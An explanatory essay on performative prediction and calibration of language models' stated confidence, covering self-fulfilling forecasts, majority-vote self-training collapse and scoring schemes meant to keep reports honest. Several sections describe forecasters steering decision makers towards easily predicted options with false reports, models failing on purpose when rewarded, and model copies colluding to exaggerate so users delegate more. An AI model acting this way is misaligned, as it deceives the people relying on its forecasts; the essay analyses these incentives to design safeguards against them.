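Language models also forecast events outside the conversation, such as elections or inflation. Developers can train them on questions whose answers are already known. The model receives a question from a past date, along with information available then, and states a probability. A program then scores the forecast against what happened. Developers must keep later information from the model, or it may just recall the answer.

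A model's report can't influence events that happened before it made the report, so the response map is flat. Under a strictly proper rule, reporting the true probability gets the best expected score, whether training uses a direct loss or a policy gradient. Other people's forecasts may have influenced those events, for example if a pessimistic economic forecast led investors to sell, but that influence is part of the history the model has to predict.

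A model trained on past events learns how likely such events are when nobody hears its forecast. This training no longer matches the model's use once people read its forecasts. In the bridge example, the model learns the 90 per cent figure, which stops being accurate once drivers hear it.

Developers could later retrain the model on questions that resolved after it published forecasts. The old forecasts would have affected the recorded outcomes, but the new ones could not. This retraining therefore works like the repeated refitting described earlier and tends towards a fixed point if people respond weakly enough to the forecasts.

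A model trained on past events may still have learnt to give whatever report scores best. Hudson adds that economic competition could favour forecasts that influence outcomes, even if no training update rewards that influence. If customers choose forecasting services by their record on live questions, a service whose forecasts make events more predictable has an advantage over one that only predicts them accurately.

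The influence of a published forecast depends on who acts on it. Hudson's examples are inflation forecasts that change what consumers do, crime forecasts that change where police go, and mortality forecasts that change who gets health care. It is an open question whether language models' forecasts have already affected markets or public decisions in this way.

A price movement after a forecast appears is weak evidence that the forecast caused it, because the same news may have influenced both the traders and the model. Even if a forecast does move a price, it may not affect the event being forecast. For example, bets on rain do not change the weather. However, a forecast of the price itself can be self-fulfilling.

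A better test would publish forecasts for a randomly chosen half of a large set of similar events and keep the rest private. If the events happen about half the time, each group would need about 800 events for a difference of 5 percentage points between the groups to be twice its standard error. That is feasible for delivery delays or hospital readmissions, but not for national elections.

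## When training changes the beliefs being reported

A training update changes the model itself, including how often its answers are right, whereas readers who act on a forecast change the world outside the model. The update affects accuracy even if the model states its confidence after answering, when the number can no longer influence that answer. If developers have no answer key and grade each answer against the model's other answers, the update also changes the labels.

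### Confidence that lags behind accuracy

Suppose a model answers 50 per cent of a set of questions correctly and its stated confidence is also 50 per cent. Each training update then raises its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and closes 5 per cent of the gap between stated confidence and current accuracy. The gap grows until each update closes as much as it adds, at 0.1/0.05, or 2 percentage points. After 200 updates, accuracy is 70 per cent and stated confidence is 68 per cent. If each update closed only 1 per cent of the gap, stated confidence would be about 61 per cent after the same number of updates.

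Training on old labels adds to the delay. If training fitted the confidence to answers the model gave 50 updates earlier, the gap in the first example would settle at 7 points instead of 2. Damani and colleagues avoid this by scoring each confidence against the answer in the same response.

When stated confidence lags behind a model's rising accuracy, the model is underconfident, and the lag fades once accuracy levels off. Lag therefore can't explain why models trained on correctness alone are overconfident. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' base model was right 39.7 per cent of the time and had an ECE of 0.53. Correctness training raised accuracy to 63.0 per cent and lowered the ECE to 0.37, the same as for a model with that accuracy that always states 100 per cent confidence. Calibration improved only because accuracy rose towards a stated confidence that was already near 100 per cent.

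Damani and colleagues suggest that a moving target may even have helped. On unfamiliar datasets, their RLCR method had a lower ECE (0.21) than two separate classifiers (0.24 and 0.33) trained to judge the finished answers of a correctness-trained model. The classifiers had a fixed target, whereas RLCR's confidence had to keep adapting as the model improved, which may have made the learning more robust.

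This is a hypothesis, and they offer two others. One is that RLCR benefits from reasoning about its uncertainty in writing, and the other is that it benefits from using one network for both answering and judging. Their check on a model that had already finished correctness training comes closest to testing the first hypothesis, because it kept the written analysis and the single network while accuracy barely changed. That model was less well calibrated than RLCR, which fits the first hypothesis, but the comparison used HotpotQA, not unfamiliar datasets, and the two runs started from different models.

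### Retraining a model that changes its own data

The response map f(p) describes what happens after a single report. The 2020 paper *Performative Prediction* defines the problem for all of a model's parameters at once. Let θ be the parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) the loss on an example z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

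PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data it produces. A stable model has the lowest loss of any model when the data it produced are held fixed. For a language model that states its confidence, each data point would consist of a question, the model's response and a mark for whether the response is right. The model's parameters determine both its stated confidence and the chance that its response is right, so training can change the data even when the stated confidence affects nothing.

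Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal parameters with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the model's parameter θ. A feature x is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx. The stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.16 and ε = 0.2, the stable model predicts 0.70 when x is 1 and the optimal model predicts 0.767, the same two probabilities as for the self-fulfilling forecast.

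Whether repeated retraining converges to a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε is now the furthest the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if ε is below γ/β. If εβ/γ is 0.4, five rounds reduce the distance to about 1 per cent of its starting value or less.

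Without curvature in the loss, a tiny change in the data can cause the largest possible change in the model. Suppose a parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ for some ε > 0, and the loss is proportional to yθ. Any positive θ produces a positive y, for which the best parameter is −1. That parameter produces a negative y, for which the best parameter is 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

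A language model's loss isn't guaranteed to have this curvature in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. For stated confidence, this is still not enough unless the predictions include the model's answers as well as its confidence, because two models can both state 70 per cent confidence when one is right 60 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent.

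The theory suggests that if accuracy is driven by a reward for correctness that does not depend on confidence, accuracy levels off and confidence comes to match it. When the two share parameters, however, training confidence can also change accuracy. Suppose a model states 90 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time, and each 10-point cut in confidence lowers accuracy by 1 point as a side effect, giving a response map with a slope of 0.1. Retraining confidence to 70 lowers accuracy to 68, and retraining it to 68 lowers accuracy to 67.8, where the process practically stops.

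### When the model's own votes supply the label

Developers without an answer key can sample several answers to a question and treat the most common one as correct. Suppose they take three samples, only two answers (A and B) ever occur, and the model gives A with probability p. A wins the vote if it appears three times or exactly twice, so its chance of winning is

f(p) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

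If we refit the model after each round so that it gives A as often as A wins, the probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, 0.899 and 0.972. Starting from 0.4, it falls to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101 and 0.028.

The fixed points are 0, one half and 1. The slope of f is 6p(1 − p), which is 1.5 at one half, so any small departure from an even split grows. The slope is zero at 0 and 1, so a model moved slightly away from certainty returns to it almost at once. The formula does not depend on which answer is true, so the updates from 0.6 raise accuracy from 60 to 97 per cent if A is right and lower it from 40 to 3 per cent if B is right.

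*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning. If the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1 geometrically. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves that a reward for matching the model's most likely answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is correct.

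More votes don't help when a model's most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this error from random sampling error and shows that extra votes reduce only the sampling error. When a model is right 40 per cent of the time and there are two possible answers, the majority of three votes is right 35 per cent of the time, and the majority of 33 votes only about 12 per cent.

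In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models with majority-vote rewards on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer's probability reached 95 per cent. Where they continued training for 300 steps, no rival answer overtook the winner on any of 1,792 decided questions. When two answers started out nearly even, sampling noise in the first few groups of answers had often determined which one won. A model that began 52 per cent confident in one answer can therefore end up nearly certain of either, and its final confidence no longer shows how weak the original evidence was.

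With a single vote, f(p) = p and every belief is a fixed point. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, give the equivalent result for a model that trains on exact samples of its own output: the expected update is zero. But because the samples are random, p would still vary randomly if each round refitted the model to ten of its own answers. The average of p(1 − p) would shrink by a tenth per round until the model always gave the same answer to a given question. Suppose the model starts at p = 0.6 on every question in a set, and A is the right answer to 60 per cent of them. It would end up certain of its answer to every question but right on only 52 per cent.

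### Why a proper score does not object

Suppose the model also states a confidence, and training scores it with the Brier loss against the vote. Because this loss is strictly proper, the model minimizes its expected loss by stating the probability that its answer will win the vote. A model that always answers A always wins, so it gets zero loss by stating 100 per cent confidence. If A is wrong, the same report scored against the truth has a Brier loss of 1, the highest possible.

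Certainty in B would score just as well, and so would any other belief that predicts its own labels. If the model's belief is one half, each answer wins half the votes, so a stated confidence of 50 per cent accurately predicts the vote. The score measures how well the stated confidence matches the label, not whether the label is true. If training also credits the model for influencing the label, certainty does better still, because of the usual preference for extreme fixed points.

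Calibration measured against the vote would look perfect throughout. Developers can detect the problem only by checking some answers against an independent source.

### Experiments with self-generated rewards

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) applied majority voting to benchmark questions without using their answers. The model produced 64 responses to each question, and the most common answer became the label. The update used 32 of those responses, giving each a reward of 1 if it agreed with the label. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1 to 54.9, although its accuracy fell slightly on graduate-level science questions. *CoRE* (Mehrish, 2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 points from this method over 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

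Other methods reward the model's certainty directly. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes Intuitor, whose only reward is "self-certainty", a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities are from treating every token as equally likely. Intuitor matched training with correct labels on mathematics and was competitive on programming. Entropy minimisation similarly rewards the model when its probabilities are less spread out, which concentrates probability on fewer continuations.

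These gains often don't last. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding agreement with the majority answer among 32 responses per question. On two training sets, this method matched the best results of labelled training. On a third, with 17,398 harder problems, performance peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while labelled training kept improving. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Because its responses agreed with one another, they received close to the maximum reward.

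He and colleagues compared five self-generated rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Performance rose and then fell under all of them, but in different ways:

| Reward | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Low entropy (two versions) | Repetitive text |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short responses |

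He et al. delayed the collapse by tuning the settings, but even the most stable ones they found failed after about 1,000 updates. The size of the training set mattered more. With at most 128 problems the model stayed stable for 600 updates, and with 512 or more it collapsed. They think a small set changes the model only locally. They also trained on 25 problems one at a time, using an entropy reward. In 22 cases training strengthened the answer the model already preferred, right or wrong, and in three it changed whether the answer was correct.

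*Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise reports a sharp decline under majority voting for three models trained on a standard mathematics dataset.

A model's average accuracy can rise even as it gets worse at many individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compares accuracy on each problem before and after majority-vote training. It classes 0.7 per cent of problems as newly learnt and 21.6 per cent as degraded, and degraded problems rarely recovered. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, 53.8 per cent of problems degraded, yet overall accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent. The stronger Qwen3-4B degraded on only 0.8 per cent.

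Most of these experiments measured accuracy but not confidence. Sumit and colleagues measured both, taking confidence from the probabilities a model gave to multiple-choice options. Over five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 questions and trained on its own answers. Accuracy on a separate test fell only slightly, from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent. But a model they had calibrated at the start became overconfident by 4.9 points, and its accuracy on the 20 per cent of questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7 to 80.0 per cent.

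The narrowing of the model's answers was traced to two ordinary design choices: the training procedure went over each answer twice, and the sampler dropped unlikely tokens. With both in place, the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60 per cent over four rounds. In a single run without either, entropy stayed flat, as it should when the expected update is zero. That run still ended 7.3 points underconfident on the test questions, so keeping a model's answers varied doesn't by itself keep its confidence accurate.

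A self-generated label can also improve calibration. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether its answer is correct and use the probability it gives to "True" to train its stated confidence. This cut the expected calibration error by 56 to 78 per cent across four small models. The label helped because it was already better calibrated than the stated confidence, and so added information that a model's certainty about a wrong majority answer does not.

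### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Zuo and colleagues' trained models beat the majority vote of the model they started from, although the one-question model predicts that training only strengthens a wrong majority. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by how updates combine across a batch. All questions share the same parameters, and at practical batch sizes a question's own update accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. The updates from wrong labels point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while those from right labels share a direction.

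Wilson and colleagues estimate that, in one batch, the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of the 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong. For all five models, the average update under majority voting pointed in the same direction as the one under correct labels. Training with correct labels still gave better final results, so small differences between the updates evidently build up over a full run.

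This benefit does not extend to confidence if the vote also supplies the confidence label. The share of responses that agree with the most common answer can never be smaller than the share that are correct. The two shares are equal when the most common answer is right, but agreement overstates accuracy when it is wrong. Suppose the most common answer is right on half the questions, where 80 per cent of responses give it. On the other half it is wrong, with 60 per cent of responses giving it and 20 per cent correct. Average agreement is then 70 per cent, but average accuracy is 50 per cent. Every error is an overestimate, so a larger batch can't average it away. This result follows from counting votes, not from an experiment on stated confidence.

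### Labels from an outside checker

A reference answer, a program's test suite or a proof checker labels the model's answers without relying on the model's own judgment. If the model is certain of a wrong answer, that answer gets a label of 0 and the model gets the largest possible Brier loss, however often it repeats the answer. He et al. point out that these checkers also stay equally reliable as the model changes, whereas a vote among the model's own answers changes with it.

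Even when an outside checker decides whether an answer is right, training can change which answers the model gives. Models have learned to fail on purpose when the reward favoured it, despite outside labels. Accuracy on the training questions can also diverge from accuracy on other questions. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with correct labels on only eight mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B came within 1 per cent of its maximum training reward after 55 updates, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 updates and gained 29.7 points. They conclude that the Llama model had largely memorised its training problems. Confidence fitted to the same eight problems would have risen with the training reward and been far too high on new problems.

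Errors by the checker also affect confidence more than accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that flipping up to 30 per cent of labels at random did not change the direction of the correctness update. But if a checker mislabels 10 per cent of answers at random, an answer with a 90 per cent chance of being right is marked correct only 82 per cent of the time, so a strictly proper score trains the model to state 82 per cent.

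### Could a model make its beliefs easier to report?

*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, and treats a model's confidence before it answers as a description of its own future behaviour. Training could improve that description or change the behaviour until a simple description fits.

Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of getting each of 100 questions right. If it honestly reports 60 per cent confidence before answering, its expected Brier loss is 0.24. Now suppose training stops the model from varying its answers, so that it is always right on 60 of the questions and always wrong on the other 40, and it knows which are which. Its honest confidence would then be 100 per cent on the 60 and zero on the 40, and its loss would fall to zero with no gain in accuracy.

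To test whether confidence training makes a model more predictable, researchers could sample each question many times before and after training and compute the average of a(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy on that question. A fall in this average would show that the model had become more predictable. Ordinary training on correctness also lowers the average, so they would need a second run that used only the correctness reward and reached the same average accuracy. Only a larger fall in the first run would point to the confidence reward.

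Swapping confidence reports between the original and trained models would help show whether training improved the reports or changed the behaviour they describe. Researchers could compare the trained model's confidence with the original model's accuracy on the same questions, and the original model's confidence with the trained model's accuracy. If the new reports predicted the old behaviour better than the old reports did, the model would have learnt something about its own reliability. If instead the old reports fitted the new behaviour better than they had fitted the old, training would have changed the behaviour.

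Neither comparison would show that the model was deliberately making itself predictable, since training can favour such behaviour without any plan. Evidence for a plan would have to come from how the trained model responds to different circumstances. For example, researchers could tell it before some questions that its confidence would be scored, and before others that it would not. If its answers varied less when it expected a score, and this held across several wordings of the instruction, the model would be adjusting its behaviour to suit its reports.

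## Scoring schemes meant to restore honest confidence

A forecaster who can influence an event can score better by making it easier to predict, and several scoring schemes try to remove that incentive. Exponential scoring rules reduce the distortion, but only by making penalties extremely uneven. The alternatives change what the forecaster predicts, which part of the loss counts, or who else gets scored. Economists and AI-safety researchers designed them for human experts, markets and hypothetical AI forecasters, and any experiments used simulated data or small networks. Any claim about how the schemes would affect a language model's stated confidence is therefore an inference from the theory.

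### One forecast for each response

When a system gives a model extra reasoning if its stated confidence falls below a threshold, Boeken and colleagues would have the model report its chance of success both with and without that reasoning. For example, the model could report a 65 per cent chance if it stops and a 90 per cent chance if it continues, and the report would stay true whatever the system then does. Climate scientists do the same when they project temperatures under several pollution scenarios.

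This works if the chance of success, given the response, does not depend on the report. Boeken and colleagues call such a target forecast-invariant. The system should delete the two numbers before the model does its extra reasoning, because they could change that reasoning if they stayed in the text.

Hidden common causes also break the condition. Suppose a reviewer escalates every answer with low stated confidence, but escalates a high-confidence answer only when she notices a flaw in it. The success rate after escalation then depends on the stated confidence.

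The list of responses must also be detailed enough. Hudson describes a diner who asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish. A forecast that the diner will dislike a restaurant may lead them to order something cheap there. Similarly, "extra reasoning" is too broad a category if the system allows more tokens when confidence is lower.

No such list could cover the ways a stated confidence might change the model's own reasoning. The nearest equivalent is for the model to state its confidence after answering, so that it forecasts success given the finished answer.

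Conditional forecasts also make training simpler. Boeken and colleagues prove that a single round of ordinary refitting produces correct forecasts if the target is forecast-invariant and every response always has some chance of being chosen. The unconditional forecast for the bridge took many rounds to approach its fixed point.

### Why ordinary scores still fail

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, it may not earn the best score. In Othman and Sandholm's example, a model understates the chance that rewriting a module will fix a bug, so that the programmer instead tries a patch that is less likely to work but whose outcome is easier to predict. The forecast for the patch is accurate in this example, but Boeken and colleagues show that the forecast for the chosen option can also be wrong.

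Keep the same chances of success, 50 per cent for the rewrite and 25 per cent for the patch, but change how the programmer decides. She now tries the patch only if the model gives it at least 40 per cent and gives the rewrite at most 40. Honest forecasts lead to the rewrite and an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If the model states 40 per cent for both, she tries the patch, and the expected loss is

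(0.40 − 0.25)² + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.21.

The model overstates the patch's chance of working by 15 points and still scores better, because the patch's failure is easier to predict than the rewrite's result.

Occasional random choices do not solve this. If the programmer picks an approach by coin toss a third of the time and otherwise follows her rule, the honest report has an expected loss of about 0.24 and the false report about 0.22.

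The general theorem applies to any scoring rule, such as the Brier or log score, that gives some wrong forecast of an easy outcome a better score than a perfect forecast of a hard one. For any such rule, Boeken and colleagues construct a decision process that picks the easy option only after the wrong forecast. No such rule can therefore guarantee honest forecasts under every decision process. The theorem does not show that a particular router or programmer behaves this way, and a developer who controls the router can check whether it does.

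### Scoring the error alone

Only the uncertainty term of the Brier loss, f(p)(1 − f(p)), rewards a forecaster for making outcomes predictable, so Boeken and colleagues propose to subtract it and score the squared error that remains. The scorer doesn't know f(p), but can estimate the error from several outcomes that follow the same report. Let n be the number of outcomes and a the share that are successes. The estimate is

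(a − p)² − a(1 − a)/(n − 1).

It is right on average. The share a varies around q = f(p) with variance q(1 − q)/n, so (a − p)² averages (q − p)² + q(1 − q)/n. The average of a(1 − a) is q(1 − q)(n − 1)/n, so a(1 − a)/(n − 1) averages q(1 − q)/n. The two q(1 − q)/n terms cancel, leaving (q − p)².

With two outcomes, y₁ and y₂, the estimate is (p − y₁)(p − y₂). The outcomes are independent once the report is fixed, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, (p − q)². A single outcome is not enough because the estimate multiplies two separate errors.

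Suppose a model states 80 per cent, is in fact right 80 per cent of the time, and makes four attempts:

| Right answers | Estimated squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.410 |
| 3 | −0.060 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.026 |
| 0 | 0.640 | 0.002 |

The probability-weighted average is exactly zero, as it should be for an accurate report. Without the correction it would be 0.04. An estimate of the squared error can be negative even though the squared error itself can't, and a developer who rounded negative estimates up to zero would reintroduce the bias.

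Boeken and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data with 2 to 46 observations and found no bias. Simpler estimates, which plug observed frequencies into the formulas, were biased in small samples. The guarantee requires that an accurate forecast exists, but it doesn't require the target to be forecast-invariant.

For the self-fulfilling event with a slope of 0.2, the accurate report of 0.70 now has an expected loss of zero, while the best report under the Brier score, 0.767, has an expected loss of 0.003. In the threshold example, the accurate report of 65 per cent also has no loss, while the strategic report of 59 per cent has a loss of 0.096.

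The scheme also removes the preference for extreme fixed points. In the bank example, reports of 10, 60 and 90 per cent all have zero expected loss. A policy gradient that starts at 55 per cent would settle at 60 per cent, whereas stop-gradient training would settle at 10 per cent. The scheme makes the forecaster indifferent between a safe bank and a failing one, but does not make it choose the safe one.

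### Several continuations from one number

To apply this to confidence stated before an answer, developers would save the text through the model's stated number and sample at least two complete continuations from there. They would grade each answer, compute the estimate, and use its negative as the reward for the confidence tokens.

Ordinary training groups don't provide an estimate of f at a particular stated confidence. If eight rollouts of the same question each begin by stating a new confidence, their average success mixes the effects of eight different reports. For example, the average might combine answers given after "40 per cent" with answers given after "90 per cent", and so estimate f at neither value.

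Developers could instead pool rollouts that state the same number on the same question. This is valid if the number comes first, because those rollouts then continue from identical text. But some numbers will appear only once, and those rollouts need a neutral reward, such as the group's average. If they received zero, which is the best expected score, the model would learn to state unusual numbers to escape grading.

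The main drawback is the extra computation. The number takes a few tokens and the answer may take hundreds, so eight numbers with four continuations each take about four times as much computation as eight ordinary rollouts. More continuations reduce the noise: for an accurate report of 70 per cent, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.21 with two continuations and 0.04 with eight. A 10-point error adds only 0.01 to the expected loss, so training would need many reports to correct it.

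The estimated error must also be the only reward the confidence tokens receive. If they also received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the best report for the event with a slope of 0.2 would be about 0.86, which produces an accuracy of 0.73. The answer tokens need a separate reward for correctness, because the estimated error gives no credit for being right. Under the estimated error alone, a model that states zero and then gives up scores as well as one that states 70 per cent and is right 70 per cent of the time.

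Stop-gradient training also leads to fixed points and needs only one continuation per report. The estimator may be more useful for choosing between finished models because, unlike the Brier loss, it does not favour a model that makes its own results predictable. Developers would then run the extra continuations only on a test set.

### Paying for the result of a decision

Decision scoring rules pay an expert partly for how good the outcome is. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and a client who always follows the recommendation. They ask which payments make it best for the expert to recommend the best action and predict honestly.

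They propose selling shares in the client's project to the expert. Each share pays in proportion to the value the client obtains, and each costs more than the last. As in the betting market described earlier, the number of shares an expert buys reveals how much the expert expects them to pay. Owning shares also makes the expert want the project to succeed, so the expert recommends the best action.

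Damani and colleagues use a reward of exactly this form, though they did not derive it this way. With correctness worth 1, a stated confidence of p earns 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. This is the same as buying 2p shares that each pay 1 for a right answer, at a total price of p². The next share always costs p, so the model should stop buying when p equals its chance of being right.

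Scoring an expert with the Brier score alone amounts to giving them 2p − 1 shares in the project's success, where p is their stated probability of success. When p is below one half, the number of shares is negative, so the expert is betting against the project. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that schemes with several experts should forbid anyone to make such a bet.

However, such a payment can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended action. This is enough when an answer is either right or wrong, because the expected value is then the probability of success. But suppose one bug fix always half works, while another works fully 51 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. If full success is worth 1 and partial success 0.5, the second fix is slightly better on average. Any substantial bonus for predicting the exact outcome would lead the expert to recommend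 the first fix, because its result is certain.

Boeken and colleagues relax this by assuming the client knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than some amount. She can then add a strictly proper score small enough that it never outweighs the difference. The rewrite and the patch differ by 0.25 in expected value, so a Brier score weighted at 0.2 would reward an accurate forecast without changing the recommendation. For the two bug fixes, the weight would have to be below 0.01, which would make the incentive to be accurate tiny.

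Hudson objects that the client must specify how much she values each outcome, which is often difficult, and that some outcomes could change what she values or whether she can report it. These problems matter more when a model advises on a career or a medical treatment than when a program checks answers against a key.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach does not help if the stated confidence itself changes the outcome, because their expert influences events only through the recommendation. If stating high confidence makes a model more accurate, rewarding the model for results leads it to exaggerate its confidence more, as does the reward used by Damani and colleagues.

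When two models have the same information, developers could instead split the job between them. One recommends an action and is rewarded according to the value of the result. The other sees the recommendation, states the probability of success, and is graded with an ordinary Brier score. The second model has no say in the choice, so it gains nothing by making one option look worse.

### Trying options at random

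In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) have the decision maker choose an option at random, using any probabilities above zero, so that the forecast for every option has a chance of being scored. The decision maker then divides the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it.

Suppose the programmer tries the favoured approach 95 per cent of the time and the other approach 5 per cent of the time. A score on the rarely tried approach is then multiplied by 20. On average, the forecaster's total loss is the sum of the losses on both forecasts, whichever approach the programmer favours. Honest forecasts of 50 per cent for the rewrite and 25 per cent for the patch have a total expected loss of 0.4375. Understating the rewrite at 20 per cent raises the loss to 0.5275, and getting the patch chosen does not reduce it.

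Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question that the assistant never marks. If every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant weights rarely marked questions more heavily, each student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked every question.

They also prove that a market for such advice needs the randomness. If some option has no chance of being tried, forecasters with different beliefs about it expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring rule can make each of them report honestly. The decision maker can make the best option as likely as she wants, short of certainty, but she must give every option some chance of being chosen, even the worst.

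This is practical for a system that routes questions between models, though hardly for a hospital treating patients. The program sets the probabilities, so they are known, and a wrong choice usually only wastes some computation or produces one poor answer. The system could send 5 per cent of confident answers to the stronger model anyway and accept 5 per cent of doubtful ones.

The scores become erratic when the program tries some options very rarely. If it tries an option one time in a hundred, a Brier loss of 0.56 becomes 56, and a single such score could dominate a training update. Hudson notes that smaller probabilities require more training data. The method also needs a forecast-invariant target, so it doesn't help when the stated confidence changes the model's own reasoning.

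### Forecasters in competition

Hudson's scheme avoids random choices by asking two or more forecasters the same question. Each receives its own strictly proper score minus the average score of the others, so these differences always add up to zero. Steering the decision maker towards an easy-to-predict option raises every forecaster's own score equally, and the subtraction cancels the gain.

In Hudson's example, a hospital can give extra care to a patient whose chance of dying is 90 per cent without it and 20 per cent with it. If a lone forecaster honestly reports both figures, the hospital treats the patient and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.16. If the forecaster falsely reports a 95 per cent chance of death even with care, the hospital withholds it and the expected loss falls to 0.09.

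Now suppose the forecaster has a rival and the hospital uses the more favourable forecast for each option. If both forecasters say 95 per cent, either can switch to the honest 20 per cent. The hospital then gives the care, and the honest forecaster scores better than the other by 0.75², or about 0.56. Both saying 95 per cent is therefore not an equilibrium, a situation in which neither can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best option and all forecasters are honest about it.

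That result requires forecasters who share the same information, and they have no positive reason to be honest about options that nobody takes. But they can't lie too wildly about those options, because a rival could profit by getting one of them chosen. The decision maker can also add some randomness, restricted to options she would accept, which avoids the deliberately terrible choices that Chen and colleagues' method requires.

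A further theorem shows that any rule that achieves this guarantee while treating all outcomes alike, so that nobody has to say which are good, must be zero-sum in the way described. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

Hudson tested the scheme on small networks that predicted which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions. The training deliberately gave them credit for influencing a simulated decision maker. Without competition, the networks got better at predicting the outcomes of the actions the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all the actions improved at first but then got much worse, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both measures of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving.

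In another test, Hudson started with networks that had already learnt to manipulate. Hudson randomly switched off some of a network's units to make two slightly different versions, which then competed. This removed the manipulation faster and more fully than training that only stopped rewarding influence. Competition against an exact copy did no better than that training, because the two methods produce nearly identical updates.

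The idea extends to a single stated confidence that affects the model's own answer. Two copies of a model could each state a confidence, and the system could write one of the two, picked at random, into the response. Each copy's score is its Brier score on the resulting answer minus the other copy's. The uncertainty term f(p)(1 − f(p)) is common to both and cancels, which leaves the difference between their squared distances from f(p). If the slope of f is below 1, both copies reporting a fixed point of f is an equilibrium.

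Many reinforcement-learning methods already subtract a group's average reward, but a rollout can still gain by making its answer more predictable, because each rollout in an ordinary group is scored on its own answer. All the rollouts in a group must be scored on the same outcome to remove this advantage.

### When the competitors are copies

Two identical copies that always make the same report always score zero, whether or not the report is honest. Honesty is an equilibrium only because each copy treats the other's report as fixed. This is easy to arrange during training, because the update can hold one copy's report constant. But a capable model might assume that the other copy will report whatever it reports. It would then expect to score zero with any report, so it would have no incentive from the score to be honest.

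The two copies' scores always sum to zero, so collusion cannot raise their combined score. But if they share another goal, such as getting users to delegate more tasks to them, they can exaggerate together without lowering it. A forecaster with different goals could raise its own score by exposing the exaggeration, so a competing model from another developer would be a better safeguard than a second copy.

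Hudson also studies a decision maker who averages the forecasts for each action. With three or more forecasters, one honest forecaster may be unable to change the average enough for the decision maker to choose the best action. In that case, honesty is assured only if groups of forecasters can change their reports together.

Unequal information can also reward a false forecast, even with only two forecasters. Suppose both know that the rewrite has a 50 per cent chance of working, but only one knows that the patch has a 25 per cent chance, and its rival says 45. The better-informed forecaster will outscore its rival by an expected 0.04 if the programmer tries the patch, but will only tie if she tries the rewrite. If she averages the forecasts, it can get her to try the patch by claiming that the rewrite has only a 10 per cent chance, which makes the averages 30 per cent for the rewrite and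 35 for the patch. Hudson's slightly different copies did not learn this kind of manipulation, but their information differed very little.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring an AI "oracle", which does nothing but answer questions, only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the event, and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Under a strictly proper rule, the oracle does best to report what it expects would happen if nobody read its answer.

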